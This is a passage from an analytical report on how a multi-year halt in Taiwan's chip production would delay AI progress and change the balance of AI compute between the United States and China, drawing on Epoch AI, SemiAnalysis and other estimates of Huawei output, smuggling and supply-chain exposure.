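The "20 months" and "15 years" estimates differ about ninefold as claims about factories, and they would still differ greatly as claims about AI. Most of the disagreement is about how quickly production would recover, because different views on algorithms change each estimate by a factor of two at most.

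### Claims about AI itself

A more careful claim is that losing TSMC would delay transformative AI by a handful of years. The reasoning follows much the same steps as the replacement curve. Nvidia would have to win capacity at Samsung, which has contracts with other customers, and adapt its designs. Someone would then have to build new fabs for all of TSMC's other customers.

Skeptics replied that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel about two, and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung. This is a fair objection to the view that advanced AI is impossible without TSMC, but the original claim was only that switching takes time. The reply also looks weaker now, because in 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* still gives TSMC a clear technology lead over Intel and Samsung, its only competitors. Besides, chips a generation behind are somewhat slower and less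 efficient, whereas the shortage of capacity would prevent companies from making most of the chips at all.

The original argument has weak points too. It assumed that Nvidia couldn't outbid Apple, which stood to lose about $10 billion of profit a month without chips. AI companies have since outbid phone makers for memory, so they might now outbid them for dies as well. More importantly, the list of steps leaves out advanced packaging, which would probably be the tightest limit. The bidding assumption may make the estimated delay too long, while omitting packaging makes it too short. "A handful of years" is still a sensible estimate for a loss that lasts five years or more, but it is somewhat too long for a three-year halt.

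*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* has the most detailed model of lost compute. It studies military attacks meant to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The model sets the effective compute that superintelligence would need, then projects each country's chips and the improvement in algorithms those chips allow. It removes whatever an attack would destroy and calculates how much later the country reaches the target. The paper roughly estimates a delay of one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, the delay never exceeds three years.

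In the model, destroying 50 to 90 percent of existing chips has surprisingly little effect if the factories survive, while an attack on the supply chain produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long. This is because the stock of chips grows so quickly. Suppose an attacker destroyed 90 percent of the world's AI chips in December 2026 but left the fabs alone. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would be back to 65 percent of the no-halt path after one year. If a halt instead cut off all new supply but left every existing chip, the world would be at 39 percent and falling.

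An attack on factories has less effect the closer superintelligence is, because the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. This agrees with the timing table, although the model makes very different assumptions about algorithms. It includes an intelligence explosion, in which AI increasingly does the research, while Whitfill and colleagues exclude one.

In a harsher version of the attack, the leading lab loses 90 percent of both its present and its future compute, and the attacker also hits the supply chain. The estimated delay is about 7.5 years, or six months if the attack comes just before the lab would have finished training. This is much harsher than a halt in Taiwan because existing chips are lost too. After three years without new supply, the world would have 6 percent of the compute it would have had without the halt, or 0.6 percent if it had also lost 90 percent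 of its existing chips. So 7.5 years is a poor estimate for the loss of Taiwan's fabs alone, though it may be reasonable for a war in which both sides also bomb data centers.

The model makes more optimistic assumptions than this report's estimate about what a government could do with the surviving chips. In the model, the state can give 90% of them to the leading lab, which uses them all for research. This nearly cancels the effect of an attack on both data centers and the supply chain. If only the supply chain is hit, the leading lab can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

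That result is arithmetically possible. If 72 percent of the 42 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026 are in the United States, nine-tenths of the American chips is about 27 million. OpenAI uses perhaps 3 million for research, so its research compute would rise ninefold, as much as it would in 2.4 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. But the government would have to shut down most commercial AI, using untested legal powers. It might do this if it believed that superintelligence was close and a rival was about to build it first. For an ordinary chip shortage, a better estimate is that a rich developer might win 10 to 25 percent of other users' chips.

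### Forecasts that assume a war

Few forecasters have tried to predict when AI would reach a given level if China invaded Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts don't mention such a conflict, and that the existing discussions of AI progress during a war are more than two years old.

The closest thing to a conditional forecast is a play-money market on the prediction site Manifold. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines* puts the chance that a war would bring AI forward at 18 percent. Traders evidently expect the damage to the chip supply to outweigh the boost from military research, as the calculations here suggest it would. But the market has few traders and doesn't estimate the length of the delay. It is also hard to settle, because nobody could observe when AI would have arrived without the war.

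*Long list of AI questions* proposes a more measurable question: how much less computing power a dollar would buy for AI training one, two, five and ten years after an invasion. It gives no answer, and even a good one would be easy to misread, since prices could triple while every existing chip kept running. Forecasts of how many AI chips the world would make each year outside Taiwan would be more useful, because published estimates differ most on that number.

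## Comparing the effect on the United States and China

The United States would lose far more AI compute than China in a three-year halt, but it would still have more at the end. It would start with roughly seven times as much as China and probably end with 2.5 to 5 times as much. China makes few AI chips, but it no longer needs Taiwan to make them, so its production could keep growing while new supply for American companies nearly stopped.

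### How much compute each country has

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares are based mainly on customs records and include Chinese-made chips. Yet Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Smuggling explains most of the difference. Those companies' chips came to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by then, or roughly 3 percent of the world total. Including them raises China's share to about 8 percent. The rest of the gap is small enough that differences in dates and methods could explain it. Neither share includes computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

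The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two methods to produce it. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000. An earlier estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk was lower, at 452,000, partly because it assumed that smugglers were moving older chips.

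Both methods depend on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling. Trade records also suggest a large hidden flow of servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Counting data centers gives lower figures for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such counts as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one Chinese site that researchers can follow by satellite. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. It should reach 104,000 by the end of December 2026 and 141,000 in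 early 2028.

Applying the customs shares to the world's 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 gives 38 million in the United States and 5.3 million in China. The Chinese figure may be too high. China had 1.8 million at the end of 2025, and adding Huawei's 2026 production, a little from other Chinese designers and another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate brings the total to only about 3.4 million. Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 could add several hundred thousand more. The United States would therefore have between 7 and 11 times as much AI compute as China at the start of a halt.

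### What China can make without Taiwan

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia will sell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the share at 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even though it assumes that Huawei will make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027.

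The next table divides Huawei's 2026 chip production by memory source. The 950PR and 950DT are versions of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, and the 910C is the previous model.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents | Could Huawei keep making it in a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-speed memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | Yes |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | No, the stockpile is nearly gone |
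| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | Yes |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | Doubtful |

Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year from Chinese parts at its 2026 rate. Until recently, it relied much more on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, and it stockpiled foreign HBM before export controls took effect. Epoch AI expects these stocks to run out in 2026, whether or not Taiwan keeps producing. If Taiwan's production had halted a year or two earlier, Huawei would have lost an important source of dies.

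HBM is now the tightest limit on Chinese production. The Chinese memory maker CXMT started only 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, but SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM and no slower memory.

The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's dies. Export controls keep it from buying EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and more expensive. Its yields are poor, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, partly because AI dies are so large. Huawei responded by shrinking them from about 665 square millimeters each in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Both chips have two dies.

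In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone dies work. With the same density of defects, about 18 percent of the 910C's dies and 35 percent of the 950's would work. Since the 950's smaller dies also take up less of the wafer, each wafer would yield more than three times as many finished 950s as 910Cs. Each 950 is weaker than a 910C, though, so computing power per wafer would only about double.

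China has an advantage in packaging, which would be the worst bottleneck for everyone else. Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades and can still import many of the tools. The main danger for China is that a war would cut off imports of those tools and of spare parts for SMIC's machines.

Chinese chips are also harder to use than Nvidia's, which a count in H100-equivalents doesn't capture. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), but only for inference. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the installation schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce them. If Taiwan's chip production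 halted, Chinese developers might have to keep training on a fixed stock of Nvidia chips while using their new Huawei chips to serve users.

### The foreign compute China would lose

China would also lose its chip imports. Nvidia would have few chips to sell to anyone, and smugglers would be competing with American companies willing to pay very high prices. Chinese companies could also lose access to the chips they rent abroad if the owners found better-paying customers or governments intervened.

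The United States had already begun to close this route. Since November 19, 2026, it has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export controls.

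Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* indicates how much China depends on foreign compute by comparing the installed base in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Strictly enforcing the rules on rented computing and smuggling, and withdrawing export licenses for the H200, would widen the American lead in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. If the American total is about the same in both cases, rented compute, smuggled chips and licensed H200s must provide roughly half of the compute Chinese firms would otherwise have in 2027.

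### Stocks and flows over three years

The next table compares the two countries over a three-year halt that begins in December 2026. The figures for the United States are based on the slow replacement curve for factories outside Taiwan and on the assumption that 72 percent of those factories' output goes to American data centers. The table does not account for wear.

In the slow Chinese case, Huawei only matches its 2026 production from Chinese parts in the first year and reaches 1 million H100-equivalents in the second. Other Chinese designers add a little. In the fast case, Huawei also uses smuggled HBM and more of the slower memory. By the third year, it is on its way to the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI considers possible for 2030 under optimistic assumptions. The yearly figures are judgments that fit those estimates.

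| Million H100-equivalents | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added in the United States | | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Added in China, slow | | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Added in China, fast | | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| **US total** | 38 | 39 | 40 | 46 |
| **China total, slow** | 5.3 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| **China total, fast** | 5.3 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 18.3 |
| US lead, slow Chinese growth | 7.2-fold | 6.6-fold | 5.6-fold | 4.8-fold |
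| US lead, fast Chinese growth | 7.2-fold | 5.7-fold | 3.9-fold | 2.5-fold |

China could add more AI compute than the United States in the first year. In the fast case it would do so in all three years, but its total would still be less than half the US total. With fast replacement outside Taiwan, the United States would add more than China every year and end with 3.4 to 6.5 times China's total.

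In the fast case, starting China at 3.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 5.3 million would only raise the final American lead from 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold, because most of China's chips would be new by then.

China would overtake the United States in total compute only after a much longer loss. If the United States received no new chips for four years and China followed the fast path, adding 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030, China would only just catch up at the end of that year. If Taiwan were lost permanently but factories elsewhere followed the slow replacement curve, China would have to keep doubling its yearly output after 2030 to overtake the United States in 2032, an extraordinary rate for a country without EUV machines. In a three-year halt, renewed supply from Taiwan would probably stop China from catching up.

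Without a halt, the United States might have pulled much further ahead. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about a hundred times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. Rhodium Group projects a 17-fold American lead by 2030 if export controls are strict and Chinese production grows slowly, or a 5-fold lead if it grows quickly. Looser controls would reduce the lead to between 3-fold and 5-fold. A halt would therefore hurt the American position most if Washington would otherwise have enforced its export controls well.

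By the end of the third year, the United States would have about 93 percent less AI compute than on the no-halt path. China's loss is much harder to estimate. If China would otherwise have kept getting a tenth of the world's chips, it would have 79 to 89 percent less compute. If export controls would have cut it off from foreign chips anyway, it would lose very little.

Over the three years, China's compute would grow by a factor 1.5 to 2.8 times as large as America's. If effective compute grew 7.5-fold a year, as it would without a halt, that relative gain would be worth about two to six months of progress. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the American lead in AI models is usually measured in months, so a gain of six months could erase much of it. But the United States leads by only months even with seven times the compute, partly because Chinese labs learn from American models,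 so a change in the compute ratio probably would not translate directly into a change in the lead.

Raw computing power also understates China's gain in inference, which means running models for users. Memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text, and by that measure Huawei's 2028 output using Chinese HBM would equal 2.8 million H100s, compared with 1 million by raw computing power. China could therefore catch up faster in inference than in training.

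### Why China's economy is more exposed than its AI

On October 6, 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate covers whole economies, so it does not necessarily contradict the claim that the United States would lose more AI compute than China in a halt. It comes from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry.

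Such tables show dependence that trade figures leave out. Suppose a carmaker spends 1 percent of its costs on Taiwanese chips and another 10 percent on electronic control units. If Taiwanese chips make up a fifth of the cost of those units, they account for another 2 percent of the carmaker's costs. Its total exposure is 3 percent, three times its direct spending on the chips.

Real supply chains have many more steps, and economists add them all up at once. If *A* is the table of what each industry buys per dollar of its own output, then *A* gives direct purchases, *A*² gives purchases through one supplier, *A*³ through two, and so on. The sum is

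*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, used global tables of this kind and found that American dependence on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, is much larger than ordinary trade data suggest. Most tables combine chips with other electronics, which blurs the result. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* used newer data that treat chips as a separate industry.

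China's greater exposure by this measure makes sense because its factories put foreign chips into huge numbers of phones, computers and appliances, many of them for export. Bloomberg Economics also expects a war to hurt China's economy more than America's, though that estimate includes lost trade and financial damage.

Results from input-output tables don't carry over directly to AI compute. The tables measure production over a year, so they leave out the AI chips already running, where the American advantage is greatest. They also measure goods by dollar value, which can differ greatly from their importance to AI. A missing one-dollar chip can stop a car from leaving the factory without affecting AI, while losing Nvidia's most advanced chips would hurt AI far more than their share of the economy suggests. Finally, a standard input-output model assumes that industries can't change suppliers,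 but Huawei has already replaced TSMC with SMIC.

Damage to the wider economy could still affect Chinese AI. If phone makers and carmakers lost their Taiwanese chips, many would presumably turn to SMIC. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC already uses a fairly small part of its capacity for Ascend dies because phone chips make better business sense. The Chinese government could order SMIC to put AI first, but that would worsen the shortage for other industries. Extra dies also wouldn't help much if memory remained the tighter limit on AI chip production.

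The United States has a similar weakness. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that American chipmakers buy more than 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China. China also has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips. A fab can stop for lack of a single material, so even a 5 percent share matters. If China withheld these supplies in a war, replacement factories in Arizona and Texas would probably follow the slow curve more closely than the fast one.

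### Who would lose more

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that American AI depends on chips made in Taiwan, within reach of Chinese missiles. He reasons that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to disable TSMC. He would therefore let Nvidia sell chips to China and let Chinese companies buy from TSMC, so that China would also suffer from losing TSMC, but he would ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. His argument implies that the United States has more to lose than China, though he doesn't quite say so.

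In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao likewise argues that competition over AI has made Taiwan more important to Washington than to Beijing. China wants the island for reasons unrelated to chips and seems to be planning an AI industry that doesn't need it. Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries. But American companies are becoming more dependent on Taiwan. OpenAI, for instance, chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip. Hsiao doubts that new plants in Arizona will make a meaningful difference in time, partly because of shortages of labor and water.

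The opposing view is that the United States would keep its lead because it has far more chips and China would lose its imports too. The closest published argument is AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which holds that compute decides the race and that TSMC belongs to the American sphere because it needs equipment from the United States and its allies. But that argument assumes TSMC keeps working. If TSMC stopped, its ties to the United States would help the United States little, and the case for a continued lead would depend on the chips each country already had.

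The two views are compatible, because one is about how much each country would lose and the other is about how much it would have left. Thompson and Hsiao are right that the supply of new chips for American AI depends on Taiwan to an extent that China's no longer does. The other side is right that China would need more than three years to overcome an American installed base seven times as large as its own. The American advantage would be safest in a short halt. After six months, the lead would still be about 7-fold, and China would have had little time to add chips.

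This comparison assumes that nobody, including China, receives Taiwan's output during the halt. China could gain new supply from Taiwan only if it obtained working fabs and packaging lines, and the people and materials to run them. In that case, the ratios in the table would no longer apply.
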